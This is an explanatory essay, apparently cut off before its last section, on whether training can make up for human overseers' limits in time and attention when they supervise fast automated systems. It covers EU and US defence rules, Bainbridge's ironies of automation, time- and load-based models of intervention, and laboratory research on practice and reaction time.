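# Can Training Make Up for the Limits of Human Overseers in Fast Automated Decisions?

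## What does overseeing a fast automated system involve, and why is training the usual remedy?

Human oversight of automation means putting a person in charge of a machine that can act without one. The machine might steer a car, hold an aircraft's altitude, sort benefit claims or track an incoming missile. The person, called the overseer, sets the machine's goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Engineers call this work supervisory control. Regulators and armed forces rely on this arrangement to make automated systems acceptable, and they usually require the overseer to be trained. People dispute whether training can achieve what regulators and armed forces want from it, especially when the machine acts faster than people can follow.

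The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) polices how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as having at least one human operator who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary, and each of these activities takes time.

A driver watching a self-steering car shows how much. Suppose the car is doing 110 kilometres an hour on a motorway, misreads the lane markings at some roadworks and begins to drift towards the barrier. Suppose too that two seconds separate the first visible drift from the point where no turn of the wheel can help. Those two seconds, in which the car covers about 60 metres, are the intervention window: the time between the first detectable sign of an error and the last moment when stepping in still does any good. Against it stands the driver's response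 time, which has four parts. Oversight saves the car only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

For an overseer, a system is fast if it leaves little time to catch a mistake before the mistake does harm. A program that computes in microseconds is slow by this measure if its mistakes take a week to hurt anyone.

### Approval, veto and review

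Organisations have a person oversee a machine in three main ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

Under an approval arrangement, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Some cars, for example, suggest a lane change and carry it out only once the driver confirms it. The driver can take as long as the traffic allows, but this makes the system slower. A subtler problem is that approval can turn into a formality. Durham Constabulary in England gave its officers a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, but left them to decide between custody and rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that the officers frequently followed the score.

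Under a veto arrangement, the machine keeps acting unless the overseer stops it. In lane-keeping, for example, the car steers continuously unless the driver intervenes. The overseer no longer controls the pace, since the machine and the road determine how much time there is to intervene. Most of the trouble with fast systems arises under this arrangement.

Review happens after a decision has been made, so it can only improve later ones. An engineer might read the logs of last week's test drives and look for bad steering decisions. Public bodies that automate large volumes of decisions sometimes have staff check a sample of them. Reviewers are not under time pressure, but the EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened and that errors outside the sample may never be found.

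Writers on military technology call the approval arrangement "human in the loop" and the veto arrangement "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these terms to the Pentagon's own. "Semi-autonomous" weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, while "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons select and engage targets themselves, though an operator can override them. The same hardware can fall into either category, so the arrangement is partly an organisation's choice about how to use a machine. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage.

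### How watching goes wrong

Psychologists and engineers have names for the ways in which overseers fail, and the names are easy to mix up.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It often arises with decision aids, which are software that alerts a person to a problem, recommends an action, or does both. The bias leads to errors of omission and commission. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver who has come to wait for the car's warnings does not brake for a stopped lorry because no warning came. A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation, as when a driver follows the navigation system's directions down a closed slip road.

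Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real reliability warrants. A driver who rarely checks a system that fails every few hundred kilometres is complacent, but checking that rarely may be sensible if the system practically never fails.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one keeps watch. Unlike complacency, it can occur even when the overseer is trying hard. A driver three hours into an uneventful night journey can be watching the road and still be slower to notice the car drifting than in the first ten minutes.

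Real crashes seldom fit neatly under these headings. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A driver relying on the car to flag the truck would have had no warning. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, whose job was to oversee the car, was watching a television show on a phone, according to the investigation that the EDPS summarises. That looks like complacency, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to detect distraction or to make sure that the driver was overseeing the car.

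The second criticism concerns what human-factors researchers would call a structural limit, which is a limit on performance that comes from human cognition or the design of the job rather than from lack of knowledge. The Tempe driver, for example, presumably knew that the job was to watch the road. How much a training programme can achieve depends on how many of the failings above are structural and how many can be corrected with practice.

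### What counts as training

"Training" covers at least five different activities, and they have little in common beyond the fact that each tries to change the person.

- Instruction and warnings are the cheapest. Someone explains to the driver how lane-keeping works, where it tends to fail, and that people trust it too much.
- In procedural drill the driver repeats a fixed response, such as gripping the wheel and braking to disengage the system, until it needs little thought.
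- Simulator practice puts the response into a setting, with traffic, darkness and other things to attend to, where a mistake costs nothing.
- Failure-exposure training lets people experience the automation failing, where instruction would only tell them that it can. The car in the simulator really does steer for the barrier, without notice, after half an hour of faultless driving.
- Team training is for crews. Pilots, surgical teams and missile batteries practise who watches what, who speaks up, and how one person hands control to another.

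"Training" can mean an hour of slides or a week of simulated failures, which could easily have different effects. A claim that training works or does not work therefore means little unless we know which kind. Experimenters have tested warnings and instruction separately from exposure to failures.

Checklists and interface design are separate remedies from training, although organisations often buy all three together. A checklist moves part of the task from memory onto paper or a screen. Interface design changes what the overseer sees, hears and can press, with features such as a seat that vibrates when the car leaves its lane or a steering system that slows down when it becomes uncertain. In the inequality above, training can change only the left-hand side, by making the person quicker or more accurate. Design can do that too, and it can also widen the window, because an earlier alarm gives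 an earlier detectable sign and a slower machine postpones the last useful moment.

Training and changes to the job can overlap. Airport screeners work with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends it as a way to keep overseers alert. The feedback is a form of training, but the inserted images also change the job, because screeners are no longer looking for something that almost never appears. If detection improves, it may be hard to tell whether the training or the change in the job was responsible.

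### Why institutions reach for it

Training is appealing partly for practical reasons. It doesn't require changing the machine, so the organization running it can order retraining within weeks, while a redesign may have to wait for the manufacturer, new tests and recertification. Training also leaves records, and an inspector can check a certificate or an attendance list far more easily than they can check whether a tired person would notice a fault in time at four in the morning.

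A better reason for training is that overseers often do lack knowledge. Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and the advisers who could override it had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly struggled to interpret the scores of a tool that predicts severe partner violence. The EDPS convincingly uses both cases to argue for proper preparation. It also names insufficient training as one cause of the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots could not respond effectively when their automated systems failed.

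The Polish and Basque cases, though, concern slow decisions. An adviser or judge who understands the score better has time to use that understanding, although the Polish advisers were also overworked and would have needed a lighter caseload to do so. These cases support training where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, but they provide little evidence about pilots or drivers who have only seconds to act.

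Blame also helps explain why training is the usual remedy. The EDPS notes that after an accident people tend to focus on the individual at the controls, and the phrase "pilot error" can hide poor interfaces, bad procedures and pressure from the organisation. If investigators find that person at fault, training them is the natural response.

### The duty to train in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns training, the usual remedy, into legal duties. It divides these duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems in their work. Three of its articles matter for overseers.

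Article 4 covers AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and applies to AI systems in general. Its 2024 wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff who operate AI systems. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and biometrics, as well as safety components of certain products. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

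In July 2026 the EU loosened the first of these duties and postponed the other two. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new Article 4 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires providers and deployers only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators' stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They made the European Commission and the member states responsible for helping through training opportunities and practical examples of how to comply.

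The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the Act's main provision on what an overseer must know.

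None of these three articles sets a minimum time that the overseer must have to respond, or requires anyone to show that a trained person can respond in the time a fast system allows. A deployer could therefore assign oversight to a competent, trained and authorised person who still has no chance of acting soon enough. One could argue that such a system breaches Article 14 anyway because it cannot be "effectively" overseen. That reading seems sensible, but its only basis is the word "effectively".

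In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also criticise the Act for naming only one psychological bias, automation bias, although overseers are likely to be subject to others. These include confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), availability bias (judging by whatever comes to mind most easily) and algorithm aversion (undue distrust of a machine's advice). They found no explanation for this in the legislative history. The reference to automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament gave some reasoning in an opinion, where it warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case and called for oversight "based on appropriate training", together with safety by design, to overcome the bias. The final recitals omit that reasoning.

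The choice affects what trainers will teach. An overseer trained only to avoid over-trusting the machine may start to interrupt it when it is right, and a needless intervention in a braking car or a climbing aircraft can itself cause harm. The Act's label also does not cover the vigilance decrement, since an overseer can miss a signal without deferring to the machine.

Laux and Ruschemeier also find the duty misplaced. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias appears in the deployer's workplace, which has its own workloads, habits and pressures. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias spoiled a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and often nobody does. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it, and they propose that the technical standards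 being drafted under the Act refer to the current state of research. That would at least tie the training to evidence about what changes behaviour. Awareness alone may not change it, since a driver can know about automation bias and still fail to notice a lorry.

### What the EU's data-protection supervisor recommends

The EDPS is more specific than the Act, though its paper is guidance and expressly does not interpret the law. It recommends that overseers learn how the system works, what its limits are, which procedures to follow, which tools let them regain control, and what their oversight is for, including whether a missed problem or a false alarm would do more damage. It also recommends that they see a sample of the system's failures and learn how to respond to the common ones. It cites research showing that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias.

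The EDPS treats time as a separate requirement that an organisation has to provide, because training cannot. The time needed depends on the question. The EDPS observes that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes a glance, while judging whether it shows a traffic offence takes longer. It wants interfaces to hand over control early enough for the person to react and think critically, and warns that time pressure can make automation bias worse, citing earlier work on aviation.

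Some of the EDPS's other advice is impractical for a fast system. For tasks that are not time-sensitive, it suggests that overseers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which makes undue deference easier to spot. It also suggests having a second person check the first one's decision, which slows the response if the two work in sequence.

### The duty to train in US defence policy

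The AI Act does not cover military systems, some of which leave people the least time to intervene. In the United States, the governing document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that no rule requires a human in the loop, although politicians and officials often cite the directive for one.

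Training is one means to that end. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, in doctrine, and in the relevant tactics and procedures. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including when an adversary is trying to fool it. The directive does not specify a number of training hours or a pass mark for reaction time.

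Besides training, it sets requirements for the weapons and their interfaces. Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators and must give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon also includes something close to an intervention window, because the operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

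New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the system, its interface and the training have together been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people, because a battery that waited for approval of each shot might not survive. But overseers also have the least time in this setting, and Patriot, an air-defence system of this general kind, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The services must still train and certify the operators of these weapons, but senior officials do not have to verify that the training is enough.

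These rules may have changed recently. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that.

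## What is the argument that better training cannot fix the problem?

Critics of human oversight argue that people who watch fast machines mostly lack time and attention, and that training cannot supply enough of either. Different authors have contributed different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. To stop a machine's error, an overseer has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act.
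2. Each of these steps takes time and attention.
3. A fast system leaves the overseer too little of both.
4. Training gives the overseer knowledge and skill, but it cannot make up the missing time and attention.
5. Therefore a trained overseer of a fast system will still fail to stop its errors.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise, that intervening involves these steps, is close to a definition. The other three are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes that the steps take time, and psychologists have measured how much. Whether the pace leaves too little time depends on the system and has to be checked case by case. The argument depends most on the claim that training cannot make up the shortfall, which is also the easiest premise to challenge.

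The argument that training cannot fix the problem needs numbers for a particular task, because showing that people have limits isn't enough. If the driver at the roadworks is half a second too slow and practice saves a full second, the conclusion is false, even though every step still takes time.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most of the argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that dealt mainly with industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

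Taking over from an automated system takes skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only been watching may have slipped back towards the novice's level. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job requires more skill than normal.

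The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over an automated plant has no time to do this and must act on very little information. Training can't supply the missing information because it can only teach how the plant works in general.

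Bainbridge cited vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also identified a more basic problem. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, and then they ask a person to check it, which she called "an impossible task". The person cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

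That seems right for retracing the machine's calculations, but it is less convincing for gross errors. A driver who holds a lane less steadily than the car can still see that the car is heading for a barrier. A machine that does better than a person on average can do worse in a particular case, and the person may be able to tell.

Bainbridge's recommendations depended on how fast a failure develops. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators might "buy time" with responses practised until almost automatic, which would take frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. Where a failure called for more actions than an operator could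 complete in time, the machine should perform some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

Bainbridge still thought training was useful, which complicates citing her as an argument against it. She wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, to practise on simulators. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should concentrate on general strategies. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the job.

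*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction. Agents produce intermediate actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and prolonged use erodes the skills that reviewing requires. In the paper's words, "Oversight degrades the overseer". The paper still recommends teaching overseers to recognise signs of fatigue, along with staff rotation and better interfaces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise warns that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, but calls for long-term investment in training overseers.

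### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes an argument that does not depend on the speed of decisions. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. All 41 relied on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green found most of the evidence contradicts.

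People make mistakes both by trusting algorithms too much and by trusting them too little. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and so detained more people.

Green doubts that training can solve the problem, for two reasons. Like Bainbridge, he thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, and governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do. He also cites earlier research which found that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

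Neither reason shows that training cannot help enough. An overseer with some remaining bias may still catch enough errors to be worth having. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He calls the upper limit of human oversight "an open empirical question" and lists operator training among the measures researchers should evaluate.

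Green's evidence also comes from settings where time is rarely the main obstacle. A judge reading a risk score, for example, has more than two seconds to respond. Green therefore gives a separate reason to expect trained overseers to fail, which is that they judge poorly when to trust the machine. This could affect slow systems as much as fast ones, so it does little to support the premise about pace.

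Green's second objection to these policies applies even if training helps somewhat. Requiring human oversight can reassure officials about a faulty algorithm and shift the blame for its errors onto the person operating it. A training certificate could do the same. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For a fast system, that evidence would have to include whether overseers have enough time to do their job.

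### The time test

The inequality from the driving example is a simple test of whether intervention can work. Both sides vary from one occasion to the next, so in practice the question is how often the overseer acts in time.

Nuclear engineers already calculate this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method called IDHEAS-ECA for estimating how likely plant staff are to fail at a task. It compares the time available with the time required, which are in effect the intervention window and the response time, and it separates two ways to fail. P_c is the probability that people make a cognitive error even though they have enough time, and P_t is the probability that time runs out. Together they give

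probability of failure = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

The NRC lists training among 20 factors that affect cognitive errors. The formula shows why better judgement may achieve little in a fast system. If time runs out on 90% of occasions, an overseer who never makes a mistake still fails 90% of the time, so training has to improve speed as well as judgement.

*HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) describes how engineers at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland applied an older method that estimates how experience affects a crew's response time. The method assumes that response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses cluster around a typical value and a few take much longer. Analysts multiply the median by 1.44 for a crew with insufficient experience, by 1 for a good crew and by 0.78 for an advanced one.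 Moving from good to advanced therefore cuts the median time by 22%, and moving from insufficient experience to advanced cuts it by 46%. Analysts also multiply the median by 1.44 for a serious emergency, which more than cancels the advanced crew's advantage over the good one.

These factors describe control-room tasks with typical response times of 2 to 60 minutes, so we cannot use them to estimate how much faster a driver might become. But they do suggest that training can be modeled as a change in the median response time that leaves the relative spread unchanged.

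The following case uses the same kind of model with invented numbers. Suppose an overseer's response times are lognormal with a median of 10 seconds and a log-spread of 0.5. The log-spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time, and here it puts about two-thirds of responses between 6 and 16 seconds. Suppose training then cuts the median to 7 seconds. The chance of acting in time is

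Φ(ln(window ÷ median) ÷ 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| Intervention window | In time before training | In time after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0002% | 0.005% |
| 5 seconds | 8% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 76% |
| 15 seconds | 79% | 94% |
| 30 seconds | 98.6% | 99.8% |

With a one-second window, training makes success more than twenty times as likely, but the overseer still fails about 19,999 times in 20,000. With five seconds, training triples the success rate, but the overseer still misses three out of four errors. With 15 seconds, it cuts the failure rate from 21% to 6%, which could well decide whether the arrangement is acceptable. Training raises the success rate most, by about 28 percentage points, when the window is a little over 8 seconds.

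This course shortens the window the overseer needs to succeed 95% of the time from about 23 seconds to about 16. By that standard, it would turn an inadequate overseer into an adequate one for systems with windows between those figures.

Training might also make overseers more consistent, but this would lower their success rate if the window is shorter than their typical response. Only unusually quick responses succeed in that case, and a consistent overseer has fewer of them. If the log-spread fell to 0.3 while the median stayed at 7 seconds, success within a five-second window would drop from 25% to 13%.

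ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from an American advocacy group, would legally require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions and let commanders waive the rule when operations required it. The proposal treats sufficient time as a precondition for training and interface design to help. It draws partly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and more time kept helping up to about seven seconds. Five seconds would therefore allow some judgement, but the table shows that successful intervention can still be far from likely. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would not by itself fix the problem.

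### The load test

An overseer can have plenty of time for each decision and still have too many decisions. This calls for a separate test, which compares the work arriving with the hours available to do it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the general form:

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time each review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time in that period.

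In another invented case, a system produces 40 decisions an hour, and each takes three minutes to review properly. That is 120 minutes of work an hour, enough to fully occupy two overseers. If training cuts the review to two minutes, the load falls to 1.33 overseers, so a single overseer still falls behind by ten decisions an hour and ends an eight-hour shift with 80 unreviewed. If a review takes one minute, the load falls to 0.67 overseers, and one person can keep up with some slack.

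The course that cut reviews to two minutes was still useful. Two overseers who previously had no spare time would now be busy for two-thirds of each hour, so they could take breaks and absorb a sudden rush. The course would fail only if the employer had bought it to avoid hiring the second overseer.

Reviewers might become faster by recognising familiar patterns sooner or by checking less. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. An organisation that measures only speed could mistake less checking for successful training.

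Overloaded people tend to cut corners without being told to. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who must choose which AI outputs to check. Every minute spent on one output delays the others, so the reviewer checks fewer as the queue grows. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect military staff under such pressure to bundle many small decisions into one approval, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission. Each of these shortcuts would clear the backlog and leave a record of human approval that involved little human judgement.

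The load test becomes harder to pass as the amount of work grows. If the work in the invented case grew by 30% a year, the overseer who started at 0.67 would be overloaded in about a year and a half. Naito calculates that at that rate, doubling a reviewing organisation's capacity through training, hiring or better tools delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the work, for example by limiting how much each person may submit, helps for longer.

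This result is theoretical, and Naito describes the underlying constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The result applies best to institutions that must accept whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital may be able to train and hire fast enough to keep up if its number of AI diagnoses depends on its caseload.

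### How far the argument reaches

The argument is decisive when the window is far shorter than the time the task takes. In the invented case, an overseer would need a median response time of about 0.44 seconds to succeed 95% of the time within one second, which no plausible training course could achieve. Cutting the ten-second median by 46%, the largest effect of experience in the Gösgen model, would still leave it at 5.4 seconds, and the overseer would succeed less than once in 2,000 attempts. With longer windows, whether training is enough depends on how much time it saves and how many failures people are willing to tolerate.

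This result depends on the ten-second median, which suits a task in which the overseer has to work out what is wrong. A drilled reaction to a single expected alarm can be much quicker. The argument also assumes that the overseer waits for an error and then reacts. A driver who has learned that lane-keeping often fails at roadworks can take the wheel before reaching them, so the two-second window does not apply. Such training avoids the time limit, but only for failures that people can predict. Bainbridge similarly demanded automatic protection only for fast failures without prior warning.

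The best reply to the argument is that its supporters may be blaming human cognition for failures caused by bad training. A crew's failure does not show that better training cannot work unless the crew was already well trained. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives reason to doubt that the Patriot crews behind the 2003 shootdowns were. Their training was too short for such a complex system and relied on rote drills, and the Army moved crews on before they became proficient. Longer and more realistic practice might have produced different results, although Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, also questions what "adequately trained" means for them.

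Where the window is at least several seconds long, this reply is a serious objection to the claim that training cannot make up the shortfall. It fails where even the fastest well-practised people take longer than the window to respond. It also becomes impossible to refute if its defenders call the training inadequate after every failure. To avoid that, an organisation would have to define adequate training in advance, then measure how often people who have completed it respond correctly within the window.

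## Which mental limits can practice shift?

How far training can shorten an overseer's response time depends on which mental limit causes the delay. Psychologists have studied several such limits for decades, sometimes by having a few volunteers practice for weeks or months and measuring what changed. Their laboratory tasks are much simpler than watching a machine, because the volunteers know which signals may come and usually expect one within seconds. If practice cannot remove a limit under those conditions, it is unlikely to do so in a car or a control room. Large gains in the laboratory may also be smaller outside it.

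### Choosing among responses

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick measured how long people took to make the right response when one of up to ten lamps lit up. They took longer when there were more lamps, but each extra lamp added less time than the one before. This regularity is called Hick's law, and psychologists usually write it as

response time = a + b × log₂(n),

where n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time needed to see the signal and move, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the options. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 and expressed the options in bits. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Two biologists at Caltech, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in these experiments at about 5 bits per second, so each doubling costs roughly a fifth of a second.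 At that rate, an operator who might face any of 64 equally likely alarms, each with its own response, would take a full second longer than an operator who might face only two.

Hyman also made some lamps light up more often than others, and people responded more slowly to the rare ones. This is a problem for overseers, because the failure of a reliable machine is a rare signal.

Practice can flatten the slope b. In 1959 Mowbray and Rhoades had one volunteer practise for tens of thousands of trials, after which choosing among four responses took no longer than choosing between two. One volunteer is thin evidence, but when Teichner and Krebs (1972) reviewed the literature on reactions to visual signals, they needed separate curves for people who had done at least 3,000 trials. Practice is sometimes unnecessary. Dassonville, Lewis and colleagues (1999) report in *Choice and stimulus–response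 compatibility affect duration of response selection* that the number of options stops mattering when signal and response match closely, as when someone reaches towards the spot that has lit up.

Three thousand trials at ten seconds each take a little over eight hours in a simulator. An overseer who met one real failure a month would need 250 years to get the same amount of practice. Drill can therefore largely remove this delay, provided trainers can list the signals in advance and assign a response to each.

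However, the gain is small in absolute terms. If practice saves the driver at the roadworks 0.3 seconds, the car travels about 9 metres less before the driver acts. That could prevent the crash when the driver has two seconds to act, but it makes little difference to an overseer who needs ten seconds to work out what has gone wrong.

### Making two decisions at once

An overseer may still be making one decision when another is needed. A driver, for example, might be judging whether to let a lorry merge when the lane-keeping alarm sounds. In the laboratory, people who have to respond to two signals in quick succession respond late to the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and they measure it by varying the gap between the signals and comparing response times to the second signal at the shortest gap and at a long one.

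The usual explanation is a bottleneck. People can take in one signal while still dealing with another, but they can select only one response at a time, so the second decision has to queue:

wait = (time to perceive signal 1 + time to decide on response 1) − (gap + time to perceive signal 2),

or zero if the result is negative.

In *Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston, 1999), six people trained for 36 sessions. They had to answer a sound by speaking and a visual signal by pressing a key, both as fast as possible. The delay in the second response fell from 353 milliseconds in the first session to about 40 by the end, and for one of the six it disappeared.

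Practice could have produced this change by shortening the first decision, even if people still made only one decision at a time. Suppose each signal takes 100 milliseconds to perceive and the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first. If the first decision takes 400 milliseconds, the second must wait 350. If practice cuts the first decision to 90 milliseconds, the second waits only 40. If the first took 50 milliseconds or less, the second would not wait at all, which would hide the bottleneck. These times are invented, but they reproduce the size of the change. Van Selst and colleagues' results fitted this account.

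Other experimenters have almost eliminated the delay in some circumstances. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2007) describe a continuing debate over whether practice removed the bottleneck in those studies or only hid it. In *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* (2006), Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington observe that practice usually leaves some interference, much more with some combinations of tasks than with others.

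Which side is right hardly matters if the overseer has drilled both decisions, but it matters a lot if one of them is new. On the bottleneck account, an unfamiliar problem takes longer to decide and delays every response waiting behind it, including thoroughly practised ones. If the merging lorry is doing something odd, deciding what to do about it could delay a well-drilled reaction to the alarm.

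The benefit of practice also varies between people. *Can Practice Overcome Age-Related Differences in the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (2004) compared younger and older people over seven blocks of practice, and the difference in their delays grew. An organisation that tests its course on recruits in their twenties may overestimate how much it will help a crew in their fifties.

### Detecting a signal without effort

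The best laboratory evidence for training comes from two papers that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977. They asked people to memorise up to four characters and then watch for any of them in a rapid series of frames, each containing up to four characters. They varied how many characters people had to remember, how many appeared in each frame, and how long each frame lasted.

They also varied whether a character kept its role. Under "consistent mapping", a target stayed a target on every trial. For example, someone might look for digits among letters, so every digit required a response and no letter did. Under "varied mapping", a letter could be a target on one trial and something to ignore on the next.

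After practice with consistent mapping, targets seemed to stand out. People found them quickly, and adding characters made almost no difference. With varied mapping, people appeared to check the characters one by one, and each added character made the task harder even after long practice. Schneider and Shiffrin called the first process automatic detection and the second controlled search.

In the second paper, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) tracked the learning as it happened. They split a group of consonants into two sets and had people search for members of one set among members of the other. Over 2,100 trials, performance improved greatly. Then the researchers swapped the sets, so that the old targets became the characters to ignore. Performance fell below its starting level because the old targets kept drawing people's attention,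 and people needed nearly 1,000 further trials just to get back to that level.

In a later review with Dumais, *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, Schneider and Shiffrin write that a loss of mental capacity mainly harms controlled processing. A response that has become automatic should therefore hold up better when an overseer has other work to do. If a buzzer always means "brake now" and a driver has braked to it several thousand times, the driver may need almost no time to notice it, understand it or decide what to do. Training would then shorten three of the four parts of the response time, more than in any other result in this section.

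However, the same review reports that automatic processes are hard to control. A driver who brakes at the buzzer without thinking will also brake at a false alarm, possibly with a lorry close behind.

Practice helps most when people can repeatedly link a signal to the same response. New failures of automation don't meet this condition, for two reasons. First, the overseer has never practised the link between the signal and the response, because nobody knew it existed. Second, the signs of a failure often look like normal operation. A car that moves left within its lane may have misread the markings, or it may be giving room to a cyclist. The overseer needs to correct the steering in the first case and leave the wheel alone in the second. Practice did little good under this kind of varied mapping, where the same signal can call for different responses.

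A software update could have an effect like that of swapping the consonants. Over a year, drivers might learn that their car brakes needlessly under bridges, and get used to pressing the accelerator whenever it does. If the manufacturer then fixes the fault, the next time the car brakes under a bridge there will be something in the road, and the most experienced drivers will be the most likely to override the brakes. Nobody has run this exact experiment, and the laboratory result comes from letters on a screen, but that result is a reason to retrain overseers when a machine improves as well as when it gets worse.

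### Staying alert

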